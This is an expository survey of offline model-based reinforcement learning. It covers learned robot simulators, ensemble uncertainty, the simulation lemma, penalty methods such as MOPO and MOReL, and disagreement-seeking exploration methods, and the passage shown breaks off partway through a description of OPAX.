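# Training policies in an offline learned simulator and deploying them to collect data where the simulator is uncertain

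## The learned simulator, its boundary and the collection loop

A learned simulator is a model, usually a neural network, that predicts how a system will respond to a control input. It learns from recordings of the system, whereas a conventional simulator uses equations that engineers wrote. Papers also call it a world model or a dynamics model. Its main use is in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error against a numerical score. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that trial and error on a physical robot is slow, expensive and potentially unsafe. In a simulator, a fall uses only a moment of computing. The monograph *Physical AI* (2026) adds that a simulated run can often restart from a saved state, while a spilled chemical or a broken part allows no easy, exact reset.

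A learned simulator is reliable only near its data. A controller may score very well in simulation because it leads into a region where the predictions are wrong. One response is to run that controller on the real system for a while, record what happens, and refit the simulator to the longer record. Researchers disagree about whether to do this and about what the controller should try to achieve while it runs.

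### From logged data to a policy and back

The *state* is a description of the system at one moment, and an *action* is the input that the controller sends to it. For the four-legged robot ANYmal D, *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) describes a state of 45 numbers: the body's velocity and turning rate, the direction of gravity, and the angle, speed and torque of each of twelve joints. The action is twelve target positions for those joints, which the controller sends 50 times a second. A *reward* is a number that scores each step, for instance by how closely the robot keeps to a commanded speed. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state, sometimes with some randomness. The *horizon*, H, is the number of steps in an episode, and a policy's *value* is the average total reward it earns over the H steps.

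*Logged data* are records of past steps, each with a state, the action taken there, the state that followed and often the reward. They come from an earlier controller, human or automatic, whose behavior determines which situations they cover. Even a long log can cover few situations. Singh examined the one data file that the developers of the Robotic World Model, a learned simulator for ANYmal D, had released. It has 10,000 rows, or 200 seconds of walking, in which the robot uses a single trotting gait on flat ground and never falls. A simulator trained on this file alone has no example of a fall, so its predictions about a stumbling robot are extrapolations.

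The loop begins with such a log. An engineer adjusts the simulator's parameters until its predicted next states are close to the recorded ones, then trains the policy in the simulator. Starting from a recorded state, the policy chooses an action, the simulator returns the next state and a reward, and the process repeats from that new state. The resulting sequence is an imagined *rollout*. After each batch of rollouts, a learning algorithm changes the policy to make actions followed by high total reward more likely. The Robotic World Model uses 100 imagined steps in each of 4,096 imagined environments for each policy update.

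Then comes a *deployment*, a period in which the policy, now fixed, runs in the real system while instruments record every step. The engineer adds the new data to the old and refits the simulator. If D₀ is the original log and Dₖ the data from deployment k, one round of the loop is:

simulatorₖ = fit(D₀ ∪ D₁ ∪ … ∪ Dₖ)

policyₖ₊₁ = train(simulatorₖ)

Dₖ₊₁ = record(policyₖ₊₁)

The loop goes back to Dyna, a family of programs in which a single process alternates between real steps and steps in a learned model. Sutton presented Dyna around 1990 in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*. In one of his mazes, a shortcut opened partway through the experiment. Only the version with a bonus for actions it had not tried for a long time found the shortcut, though it earned reward at a slightly lower rate before the shortcut opened.

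Even when every step of this loop works as intended, a deployed policy yields data only about its own actions. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a retailer that places its usual order and sells out. The retailer learns that all the stock sold, but not whether a larger order would have sold too. Refitting the demand model to more weeks of the same order does not fill that gap.

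Refitting the simulator can also make it worse for training policies, even when its predictions improve. Singh trained each of 18 copies of the released ANYmal simulator a little further on fresh data from a hand-built physics model, which stood in for the real robot. All 18 then predicted better than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead, but policies trained in 13 of them failed. The experiment covered one robot and one gait and used no hardware, so the proportion means little elsewhere.

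### Learned and hand-built, offline and online

A hand-built simulator comes from first principles or from knowledge of the robot's motors, and it errs where its makers left something out. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues, 2024) names contact between objects as a typical omission. Its equations still apply, however, in states that nobody has recorded. A learned simulator can pick up the effects of friction and worn gears from logged data without anyone having to model them, but nothing constrains its predictions to obey physics away from that data. The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) describes a similar trade-off, in which learned simulators need less manual construction but can produce trajectories that look plausible and are physically invalid. When deploying a policy, the practical difference is where the errors lie. A missing friction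 term tends to distort every push in much the same way, while a learned model may be almost perfect for gentle pushes and useless for hard ones.

The loop also differs from continual online learning, such as Dyna, where every real step can change the policy immediately. The loop starts from one fixed log and changes the policy only between deployments, of which there may be very few. Without any deployments, the problem is purely offline. Hou and colleagues cite DiWA, which adapts robot policies entirely inside a frozen simulator, and contrast it with newer systems such as VLAW, which alternates between collecting real data to improve the simulator and generating simulated data to improve the policy.

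### Two kinds of uncertainty

The *model boundary* is the edge of the region of states and actions where the simulator's predictions are reliable. In *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) sort imagined rollouts by where they lie relative to this boundary, and want to encourage those that run along it. Rollouts well inside the boundary add little to the model, and those far outside are hallucinations.

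The engineer doesn't know the simulator's boundary in advance and has to locate it by estimating uncertainty, which comes in two kinds. *Epistemic uncertainty* is due to lack of data, and more data can remove it. *Aleatoric uncertainty* is randomness in the system itself, which remains however much data arrives. If a coin may be bent, for example, a few hundred tosses will settle how often it lands heads, but the next toss will still be random. A policy that sought out prediction errors of any kind could use all its deployments to collect data on this sort of randomness, which wouldn't improve the simulator's predictions.

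The usual estimate of the epistemic part is *ensemble disagreement*. The engineer trains K models on the same data, typically from different random starting points, and compares their predictions for a state s and an action a. Liu and colleagues use this formula:

u(s, a) = [ ‖f₁(s, a) − m(s, a)‖² + … + ‖f_K(s, a) − m(s, a)‖² ] / (K − 1)

Here fₖ(s, a) is the prediction of model k and m(s, a) is the mean of all K predictions. The divisor is K − 1 because the mean is computed from the same K predictions, which makes the squared distances from it slightly too small. When each prediction is a single number, u is the sample variance and its square root is the standard deviation.

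The K models make similar predictions where data are plentiful because they all have to fit the same examples, but nothing in training makes them agree where there are no data. If the models learn to predict an average, their disagreement shrinks with enough data even when noise makes single outcomes unpredictable. Disagreement will also be small where the simulator is wrong if all the models share the same error, perhaps because they have the same architecture and the same gap in their data.

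### How small errors grow

A simulator that is accurate for one step can be badly wrong after a hundred, because each prediction becomes the next input. Suppose that its one-step error on real states is at most δ, and that it stretches the gap between any two input states by a factor of at most L. If the same actions go into the simulator and the real system, the imagined state after t steps differs from the real one by at most

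δ (1 + L + L² + … + L^(t−1)).

Each step adds a new error δ, and the simulator can multiply the existing gap by up to L. With L = 0.9, the total never exceeds 10δ. With L = 1, it can reach 100δ after 100 steps. With L = 1.05, it can reach about 2,600δ in the same number of steps, which would make the prediction useless in most systems.

Singh's audit measured this by comparing simulators trained on their own eight-step rollouts with simulators trained only on single steps. The single-step simulators were more accurate one step ahead, but at 100 steps, which is two seconds of walking, their error was 2.6 times as large as that of the others. An engineer who checked only one-step accuracy would therefore have picked the worse simulator for long rollouts. The length of the training rollouts also determined whether a simulator amplified or damped its own errors.

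Policy training makes the problem worse because the learning algorithm searches for high imagined reward, and some of the highest values come from simulator errors. When a policy earns imagined reward from these errors that it would not receive in the real system, this is called *model exploitation*. The average error over the log gives little warning of it, because the search favours errors that raise the policy's imagined reward rather than sampling errors at random. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) concludes that a model used to train a policy is not enough by itself to certify that policy.

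### The simulation lemma

A classical theorem, the simulation lemma, limits how much reward simulator errors can cost. It measures error in *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Suppose that, for every state and action, the simulator's probabilities for the next state are within e of the true ones in total variation, and that each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. Then, in the version that Wagenmaker and colleagues give, the policy that is best in the simulator satisfies

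value in reality ≥ best possible value in reality − 2H²e.

The horizon is squared because the simulator has up to H chances to make an error over H steps, each with probability at most e, and one error can affect up to H steps of reward. The factor of 2 arises because the simulator may both undervalue the truly best policy and overvalue the one it ranks first.

With H = 10 and e = 0.001, the lemma bounds the loss at 0.2 out of a possible 10. With e = 0.05, the bound is the full 10, so it gives no guarantee. For a rollout of 100 steps, keeping the bound to a tenth of the maximum loss requires e to be at most 0.0005.

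The bound is this severe partly because of how it is proved. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, note that the usual argument lets misplaced probability add up over steps until it exceeds 1. They instead track the overlap between the real and simulated distributions. This overlap is at least 1 − e after one step and (1 − e)^t after t steps, so the expected rewards after t steps can differ by at most 1 − (1 − e)^t. Summing this over ten steps and doubling it as before gives a permitted loss of about 0.09 for e = 0.001 and about 3.9 for e = 0.05. The bound for e = 0.05 is still weak, but it now rules out some losses.

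The lemma needs a single e that holds for every state and action, including those with no data. A learned simulator doesn't provide such a number, and a better proof would not change that. Total variation is also a harsh measure for a robot. If the puck really stops at 50.0 cm and a deterministic simulator predicts 50.1, the distance between the two distributions is 1, the maximum. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second form of the lemma that fits logged data better. It replaces the worst-case error with the average error on the data and adds a term for how far the policy departs from the one that collected the data. The guarantee is then strongest for policies that behave much like the old controller and weakens as they depart from it.

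### A puck on a table

To illustrate the choice of policy, suppose a robot gives a puck one push along a table 100 cm long. Its reward is the distance the puck travels, and beyond 100 cm the puck falls off. The log contains pushes of 1 to 4 newtons (N). Five models trained on that log predict the distance for three candidate forces.

| Force | Predictions (cm) | Mean (cm) | Standard deviation (cm) | Mean minus 10 standard deviations |
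|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 N | 20, 20, 21, 19, 20 | 20 | 0.7 | 12.9 |
| 5 N | 48, 52, 50, 55, 45 | 50 | 3.8 | 11.9 |
| 8 N | 60, 95, 80, 120, 45 | 80 | 29.4 | −213.7 |

A policy that maximises the mean prediction pushes with 8 N, twice the largest force in the log. It does so even if a predicted fall scores zero, because the mean for 8 N drops only to 56. Subtracting ten standard deviations from the mean makes 2 N the best choice, though narrowly. If the weight on the standard deviation is between 1.2 and 9.7 instead of ten, the best choice is 5 N, and below about 1.2 it is still 8 N. The log does not determine the right weight. A weight as large as ten may be reasonable, because Singh found that disagreement in the ANYmal simulator ranked errors well but greatly understated their size.

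For gathering data, the 2 N push is safe but almost useless, because the models already agree about it. Choosing the force with the greatest disagreement gives 8 N again, where one real push would show several models to be wrong but might knock the puck off the table. Choosing the greatest disagreement only among forces for which no model predicts a fall gives 5 N. This may be a sensible compromise as long as the truth lies within the spread of the predictions. It could lie outside if, for example, the table has a slick patch starting at 45 cm that no gentle push ever reached. All five models could then predict that the puck stops near 50 cm, while the real puck slides over the edge.

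Researchers disagree about how a policy should respond to the simulator's uncertainty. Some penalize uncertainty to keep the policy where the simulator has data. Others reward it, sending the policy to places where the models disagree. A third group doubts that a rough simulator can teach the task at all and would use it only to learn how to explore, while a fourth deploys the task policy anyway and expects to use its failures to correct the simulator. Those who put safety first accept exploration only inside a *safe set*, the states or policies for which the constraints hold under every model consistent with the data. Some methods combine these approaches. Liu and colleagues, for example, reward disagreement but discard imagined rollouts in which it stays abnormally high. Every option has drawbacks. Parikh and colleagues prove that when the system has not changed and the untried action is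 worse, every trial of that action loses value, yet a policy that avoids the action will never collect data that reveal a change affecting only that action.

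## The view that the policy should stay where the simulator has data

The argument for caution starts from model exploitation, which is most likely where data are thin. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, saw this effect when they trained policies for four simulated creatures that run or hop. They used a learned simulator with no safeguard and kept testing the policies in the true physics. At first the policies did about as well as those from earlier offline methods, but for three of the four creatures, performance could drop sharply after a few hundred more rounds of training.

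Taking a bad action is also a more serious mistake than avoiding a good one. If a policy avoids a good action because nobody has tried it, the robot performs somewhat worse than it could, but if it takes a bad action because the simulator overestimates how well it works, a real robot can fall. The fall would reveal the error, but in the purely offline setting there is no later round of training to correct it. MOPO and MOReL, two methods from 2020, are training procedures based on this argument.

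### MOPO: a penalty for uncertainty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, train the policy in the simulator on an altered reward:

penalised reward(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

Here u(s, a) estimates the simulator's error and λ is a weight. If u is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough, a policy's penalised value in the simulator cannot exceed its value in reality.

The proof uses discounted rewards instead of a fixed horizon. A reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times its face value, with γ slightly below 1. Let V(s) be the real value of a policy from state s onward. Suppose the policy runs for j steps in the simulator and then continues in the real system from wherever it has got to. With j = 0 this gives the real value, and as j grows it approaches the imagined value. Raising j by one replaces a single real transition with a simulated one, which changes the value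 of what follows by

G(s, a) = (mean of V over the simulator's next states) − (mean of V over the real next states).

Adding up all these replacements, each discounted by when it occurs, gives

imagined value − real value = γ × E[ G(s₀, a₀) + γ G(s₁, a₁) + γ² G(s₂, a₂) + … ],

where E is the average over imagined rollouts.

Nobody can compute G, because V depends on the real system, but it has a limit. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, V lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). A simulator whose next-state probabilities are off by e(s, a) in total variation can therefore shift the mean of V by at most e(s, a)/(1 − γ). Suppose that u(s, a) ≥ e(s, a) everywhere, and set λ = γ/(1 − γ). Then γ|G| is never more than λu, and so

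real value ≥ imagined value − λ × E[ u(s₀, a₀) + γ u(s₁, a₁) + … ] = penalised value.

Everything on the right comes from imagined rollouts, so the engineer can compute this lower bound without touching the real system.

The bound also limits how far the trained policy's real value can fall below that of any comparison policy. Let U be the comparison policy's discounted total of u along its imagined rollouts. The trained policy has the highest penalised value, so its real value is at least the comparison policy's penalised value. That penalised value is at least the comparison policy's real value minus 2λU, because the simulator may underestimate the real value by up to λU and the penalty subtracts another λU. If the comparison policy is the controller that produced the log, U should be small, so the trained policy should do about as well as that controller or better. This guarantee depends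 only on uncertainty along the comparison policy's own rollouts, whereas the simulation lemma needed one error limit for every state and action.

In practice, the theoretical value of λ penalises uncertainty too heavily to be useful. With γ = 0.99, λ is 99, so an uncertainty of 0.01 cancels almost all of the largest possible reward. Yu and colleagues tune λ instead. Each network in their ensemble predicts a mean and a spread for the next state, and u is the largest of these spreads. They acknowledge that this u is not theoretically guaranteed to be a bound. It also includes aleatoric uncertainty, so it penalises noisy states even where data are plentiful. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), later methods of this type typically use ensemble disagreement.

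Yu and colleagues compared MOPO with MBPO, the algorithm they had modified to make it, which has no penalty. They used 12 logs of simulated runners and hoppers, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. MOPO scored higher on 11 of the 12. On one log for a two-legged runner called the half-cheetah, MOPO scored 63.3 and MBPO 9.7. The exception was a hopper log that included expert data, where MOPO scored 23.7, MBPO scored 56.0, and copying the logged actions scored 111.9. MOPO also did poorly on logs from a single half-trained policy. Yu and colleagues suggest this may be because those logs contain too little variety in their actions for the model to generalise.

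The penalty still lets a policy go beyond the logged data. In another test, the log contained data of the half-cheetah running, and the new reward was for jumping. MOPO's policy scored 4,017, compared with 2,971 for MBPO and 1,809 for the best logged episode. It had reached states that were not in the log but where the simulator's predictions were still accurate.

### MOReL: a hard stop

MOReL classifies each state-action pair as known or unknown. Kidambi and colleagues train four models and take the largest distance between any two of their predictions for the pair. If that distance exceeds a threshold, the pair counts as unknown and the imagined rollout moves to a state called HALT, where it stays and receives a large negative reward at every step. A policy trained in this altered simulator learns to avoid the unknown region.

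The method has a similar guarantee. The altered simulator can overestimate a policy's real value by no more than the terms for errors in the starting state and inside the known region. The trained policy may still be worse than the best possible one, by an amount that depends on when the best policy would first enter the unknown region. If it enters after T steps, the relevant term is proportional to γ^T. With γ = 0.99, γ^T is 0.90 for entry at step 10 and 0.007 for entry at step 500.

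In the puck example, the largest gap between two models' predictions is 2 cm for the 2 N push, 10 cm for 5 N and 75 cm for 8 N. A threshold of 20 cm rules out only the 8 N push, and the policy chooses 5 N, with no penalty subtracted from its predicted value. A threshold of 5 cm also rules out 5 N, leaving only the 2 N push. Yu and colleagues argue that a gradual penalty has an advantage over a threshold in longer tasks, because the policy can take a few risky steps and then return to states that the data covers.

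The reward after the rollout stops also matters. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps MOReL's construction but sets this reward to zero. That penalizes stopping only if continuing would have earned a positive return. A robot that receives a small negative reward at every step could get a higher return by heading straight for the unknown region.

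On the same 12 types of log, MOReL averaged 64.4 and MOPO 36.6, though MOPO scored higher on all four half-cheetah logs. The two methods also differ in how they train the policy, so we can't tell from these averages whether a threshold is better than a penalty.

### Long rollouts on real robots

MOPO and MOReL worked well on simulated bodies. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) applied the penalty to walking robots, with imagined rollouts of 100 steps. Its simulator, RWM-U, adds an uncertainty estimate to the Robotic World Model. A shared network takes the last 32 observations and actions, and five output networks each predict the next observation. The mean of the five predictions becomes the next input, and their variance is u. On ANYmal D, this variance rose with the actual prediction error, but it is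 not an upper bound on that error, so MOPO's guarantee does not apply.

The policy learns by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm in legged robotics that limits how far each update changes the policy. The policies worked when λ was 1. At 0.5 or below, they earned high imagined reward, but the robots collided with things or could not walk. At 2 or above, the robots stood still or barely moved. Li and colleagues could see this because they ran the policies outside the learned simulator. An engineer with only the log could not check λ this way, so even this cautious approach may need a few real trials to choose it.

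Li and colleagues tested the new method in simulation on a Franka robot arm, ANYmal D and the humanoid Unitree G1, each with logs from random, half-trained, expert and mixed policies. They compared it with CQL, which learns without a simulator, two versions without a penalty, and a version that used RWM-U and the penalty but learned with MOPO's original algorithm instead of PPO. Several of these baselines were competitive on the arm. On the walking robots, the new method did best, and the versions without a penalty led to falls and collisions.

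Policies trained this way then walked on the physical ANYmal D and G1. For ANYmal D, Li and colleagues varied the mixture of data from a hand-built simulator and from the real robot, and measured performance on hardware:

| Training data or comparison | Normalised score |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 simulated steps | 0.82 |
| 800,000 simulated, 200,000 real | 0.91 |
| 600,000 simulated, 400,000 real | 0.78 |
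| 400,000 simulated, 600,000 real | 0.59 |
| Policy that collected the data | 0.79 |
| Policy trained online in a tuned hand-built simulator | 0.88 |

The best mixture clearly beat the policy that had collected the data. Its lead over online training is small, given an uncertainty of 0.03 on its score. The decline with more real data is the more surprising result. Li and colleagues attribute it to the real log, which came from a competent policy kept inside a safety boundary and so had few failures to learn from. The hand-built simulator supplied the falls. (They put their total real data at about an hour, or 200,000 steps, which makes the two mixtures with more than that hard to interpret.)

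### Staying close without an uncertainty estimate

Other recent systems use different methods to keep the policy near the data. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent trained to find diamonds in Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. The agent never played the game during training. Finding a diamond takes an experienced player about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

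Dreamer 4 first learns to predict the video and to imitate the players. It then improves its policy in imagined rollouts that start from recorded moments, with a penalty for action probabilities that differ from those of the imitation policy. The penalty discourages actions that a player would be unlikely to take in the current state, but it does not directly discourage visiting unfamiliar states, which the policy can still reach through a series of individually ordinary actions.

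Hafner and colleagues tested the agent in 1,000 hour-long episodes, each in a new world. It made an iron pickaxe, which is needed to mine diamonds, in 29% of them and found a diamond in 0.7%. An imitation policy built on Gemma 3, a much more broadly trained model, made the pickaxe in 11%. Practice inside the simulator therefore added a good deal to imitation, even though the simulator had a memory of only 9.6 seconds and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason. Still, the agent was far from reliable at finding diamonds. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that an earlier Dreamer, which learned by playing with simpler controls, found them in every training run.

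Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *World-Gymnast*, use neither an uncertainty penalty nor a term that ties the policy to its starting point. Their policy controls a WidowX robot arm from camera images and a written instruction, and it begins as an imitation of recorded demonstrations. A learned video simulator then generates up to 40 steps of each attempt, and the model GPT-4o judges from the video whether the task succeeded. The main restraint is on where rollouts begin, since the simulator does not work from images far from its training data. Sharma and colleagues ran each policy 50 times per task on a real arm:

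| Task | Imitation only | Training in a hand-built simulator | World-Gymnast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
| Eggplant into sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Eggplant into basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |

The gains on the two eggplant tasks are far too large to be chance. Evidently, a policy can benefit from a learned simulator without an uncertainty penalty, at least when the policy starts out competent, the simulator was trained on a wide range of data and the rollouts are short. Sharma and colleagues did not test whether a penalty would have helped further, and they warn that policies trained this way may exploit hallucinated physics.

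### What a cautious policy brings back

The main objection is that a policy which avoids uncertainty collects data only where the simulator already has it, so the next policy, trained in the refitted simulator, stays in the same region. With a weight of ten on the standard deviation, the puck robot pushes with 2 N. Pushing with 5 N would become the better choice if the models' disagreement about it fell just slightly, from 3.8 cm to 3.7 cm, but a hundred more pushes at 2 N may not reduce that disagreement at all.

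No offline algorithm can remove the limit that the log places on the policy. Kidambi and colleagues trained MOReL on two logs of equal size for each simulated robot, one from a random policy and one from a partly trained policy. On the half-cheetah, MOReL's policy scored 2,698 when trained on the random policy's log and 6,028 when trained on the other. They also prove that there are systems in which every offline method loses reward because the best policy sometimes takes actions missing from the log. If γ = 0.99 and such actions make up 0.2% of the best policy's discounted time, or about a fifth of one step, the loss in the worst case is at least 1.1 times the largest one-step reward.

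Defenders of caution can reply that the process need not stop after one deployment. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) describes MOPO as a single iteration of MBPO, which alternates between fitting the model and training the policy. BREMEN, another method from 2020, repeats the whole loop over a handful of deployments. With a weight between 1.2 and 9.7, the puck robot already pushes with 5 N, one newton more than any push in the log. A few real pushes at 5 N would make the models agree at that force and probably reduce their disagreement at 6 N, so the next policy could push a little harder.

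The lower bound provides a natural test for this outward movement, which is to deploy the new policy only if its penalised value exceeds the value of the controller now in use. The test is only as reliable as the uncertainty estimate, and it concerns average reward, which can be high despite a rare accident.

Some evidence suggests that redeploying helps. Sharma and colleagues recorded about 100 real attempts at each task, refitted their simulator to them and trained the policy again. The policy's success rate at closing the drawer rose from 62% to 95%. They also trained a policy in the original simulator from a picture of the test scene, with no new attempts, and it reached 100% on that task, although performance on the other tasks generally got worse. The improvement to 95% may therefore be due as much to extra practice as to the new data. Hafner and colleagues, whose agent learned entirely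 offline, suggest adding small amounts of corrective online data as one of the next things to try.

A policy that moves outward in small steps can also get stuck. It leaves the data only where the predicted gain outweighs the penalty for uncertainty, so it may never cross a stretch of poor or uncertain reward to reach higher reward beyond it. In Sutton's maze, such a policy would have had even less reason to leave the old route than the versions of Dyna that missed the shortcut.

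## The view that the policy should seek states where models disagree

Changing the sign of MOPO's penalty turns it into a bonus. The reward becomes r(s, a) + w u(s, a), where w is a positive weight, or u(s, a) alone if the deployment is only for collecting data. A policy trained on this reward seeks the states that a cautious policy avoids, and in the puck example it pushes with 8 N. Once the engineer refits the models to data from such a state, they disagree less there and the bonus shrinks, so the next exploration policy goes somewhere else.

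Supporters of this view accept lower reward during a deployment in exchange for a simulator that is reliable across a wider range of states. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how well disagreement identifies the states where more data would help, and on the downsides of visiting them.

### What a real step would reveal

The usual justification comes from the theory of experimental design. Suppose the engineer has several models that fit the log equally well and treats each as equally likely to be right. One real step makes some of them more credible and others less. The *information gain* is the size of this change in belief, measured in bits. Nobody can know it before taking the step, but its average over the predicted outcomes depends only on the current models:

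expected information gain = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

Here H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. In *Model-Based Active Exploration*, Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez (2018) derive the formula from Bayes' rule. Under this rule, observing an outcome multiplies a model's probability by p(outcome | model) / p(outcome). Averaging the logarithm of that factor over models and outcomes gives the first entropy minus the second. The first is the total uncertainty about the next state. The second is the aleatoric part, which would remain even if the engineer knew which model was right.

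Take two models that predict whether a push sends the puck off the table:

| Chance of a fall, model 1 | Chance of a fall, model 2 | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |

The engineer would put the chance of a fall at 50% in every row. A single push shows which model is right in the first row but reveals nothing in the last, because both models there predict a 50% chance of a fall.

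For a prediction that is a number with bell-shaped noise, let u be the variance between the models' predictions and v the variance of the noise. Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems*, show that the gain from a whole rollout is at most the sum of ½ log(1 + u/v) over all its steps and all the numbers in the state. If the puck's stopping point varies by 2 cm from push to push, this comes to 0.08 bits for the 2 N push, 1.1 for 5 N and 3.9 for 8 N. If hard pushes were much more erratic, with noise of 30 cm at 8 N, that push would yield only 0.5 bits and the 5 N push would be the most informative. (For a hand-built simulator with a few unknown parameters, such as mass and friction, Fisher information plays a similar role.)

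### The noisy television

An older form of artificial curiosity rewards an agent for prediction error. Its standard failure is the "noisy TV" problem, in which the agent can watch a screen of random static forever because no amount of data makes the next picture predictable.

*Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) uses disagreement between models as the reward. Where outcomes are random, this reward fades as data accumulates because the models all converge on the average outcome, but they converge more slowly when there is more noise. An average over n samples has an error variance of v/n, where v is the variance of the noise. If a pushed object's final position has a standard deviation of 30 cm, it therefore takes 225 times as many pushes to bring disagreement down to the same level as it would with 2 cm. Dividing disagreement by v corrects for this,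 but many methods use disagreement alone.

Shyam and colleagues tested their method, MAX, on a chain of states with a random trap at one end. The trap slowed MAX down, but MAX still explored the chain. In their tests on simulated robots with a little added noise, a policy rewarded for prediction error did poorly.

### Looking for novelty before reaching it

Even without noise, prediction error has another drawback. The agent can compute it only after visiting a state, so training sends the policy back to places that were surprising once and may no longer be. The agent can compute expected information gain before a visit. Suppose a robot's models agree about walking down a corridor but disagree about what happens when it pushes the door at the end. Imagined rollouts that reach the door receive the bonus, so the policy can learn to walk there before the real robot has touched the door.

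MAX begins with random actions and trains each model in its ensemble on a different subset of the collected data. At each simulated step, a randomly chosen model predicts the next state, and the reward is the expected information gain. For continuous states, the exact entropy is intractable, so MAX uses a related measure, Rényi entropy. It then runs the policy in the environment and uses the new data to update the ensemble. In the robot experiments, Shyam and colleagues regularly trained a new exploration policy from scratch so that it would not keep returning to states the models could now predict.

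In a chain of 50 states, with the left and right actions swapped in about half of them, MAX tried every transition in around 15 episodes. Two established exploration methods had tried 40% of them after 60 episodes, but those methods were also trying to earn reward. A U-shaped maze for a simulated four-legged robot gives a better comparison. MAX reached the far end in 40 episodes, or 12,000 steps. By then, policies trained only on states already visited had got about halfway, including one that used the same measure of disagreement as MAX.

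However, none of these methods produced a simulator that could be used to plan a task in the maze, even with larger models and longer training. Shyam and colleagues attribute this partly to errors that compound over long rollouts, which can occur even when the data cover the whole maze.

MAX also adds up the gains along a rollout without accounting for what the models would learn from the earlier steps. In the chain, it therefore planned to alternate between two uncertain states, although the second visit to either would yield a smaller gain than the first.

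### A simulator for tasks not yet chosen

*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to agents that see only camera images. Its method, Plan2Explore, compresses each image into a list of numbers, and five small networks predict the list for the next image. The reward is the variance between the five predictions. Each network assumes the same fixed amount of noise, so the second entropy in the formula is constant and the expected gain depends only on how far apart the predictions are. Plan2Explore starts with data from a few random episodes, then alternates between training an exploration policy in the simulator and running that policy to collect more data. It did better than a version that could plan at most one step beyond the recorded states.

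The policy explores without a task. Afterwards the engineer writes a reward function, uses it to score the recorded states and trains a task policy entirely in the simulator. On 20 simulated control tasks, policies trained this way came close to Dreamer, which received the task's reward from the start, and on one hopping task they beat it.

In a further test, Sekar and colleagues let Dreamer collect data while it learned to make the half-cheetah run forward, then used its simulator to train policies for running backward and for flipping in either direction. The results were about as bad as with random data, whereas Plan2Explore's simulator worked for all four tasks. Each experiment used only three random seeds, but the gap was large. Data from a task policy are therefore a poor choice when the engineer does not yet know what the simulator will be used for.

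### Disagreement that affects the task

An engineer with a single task may have little use for such a broad simulator. Ball, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2020), in *Ready Policy One*, object that a policy which seeks only disagreement can spend its time in states that have nothing to do with the task, and that it may be unsafe on a real robot. Their policy instead maximises

(1 − λ) × total reward + λ × total disagreement about the reward.

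The weight λ is at most 0.5. Because the second term measures disagreement about the reward instead of the next state, the policy gets no bonus for uncertainty about a swinging cable unless the cable affects the reward. On the half-cheetah, this choice raised the median score after 100,000 steps from 319 to 390. The gains on three other simulated robots were smaller.

Ready Policy One chooses λ from a set of candidates. After each deployment it measures the simulator's error on the new data, and the larger the error, the more likely it is to choose the same λ again. It treats a large error as a sign that the data were new to the simulator. But this error also includes aleatoric noise, so in a noisy system the rule could favour whichever λ leads to the most random states. A second rule ends a deployment once new data vary in much the same directions as the data already collected during that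 deployment.

Ball and colleagues compared the method with a greedy policy, which maximises predicted reward and adds random noise to its actions. These are median scores over ten seeds after 100,000 steps:

| Method | Half-cheetah | Ant | Swimmer | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy policy | 261 | 186 | 62 | 487 |
| λ fixed at 0.5 | 283 | 217 | 63 | 570 |
| Ready Policy One with λ = 0 | 319 | 223 | 41 | 604 |
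| Ready Policy One | 390 | 238 | 64 | 620 |

The third row has early stopping but no reward for disagreement. On the hopper and the ant, early stopping alone accounts for most of the improvement over the greedy policy, so disagreement contributes less there than the last row suggests. Its contribution is clearer on the half-cheetah. A larger λ tended to speed up learning on every robot except the hopper, where it slowed learning, which is a reason not to fix λ in advance.

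### Optimism about how to get there

To reach an informative state, an exploration policy may have to pass through states where the simulator's predictions are poor. If the average prediction is that the robot cannot reach the informative state, a policy trained on averages will not steer it toward that state, even though some models consistent with the data predict that it can get there.

The method of Sukhija and colleagues, OPAX, resolves such doubts in favour of exploration. Its model gives a mean prediction μ(s, a) and an epistemic standard deviation σ(s, a) for each number in the state. The training algorithm chooses the policy together with a second function, η, whose values lie between −1 and 1, and imagined rollouts follow

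next state = μ(s, a) + β σ(s, a) η(s) + noise.

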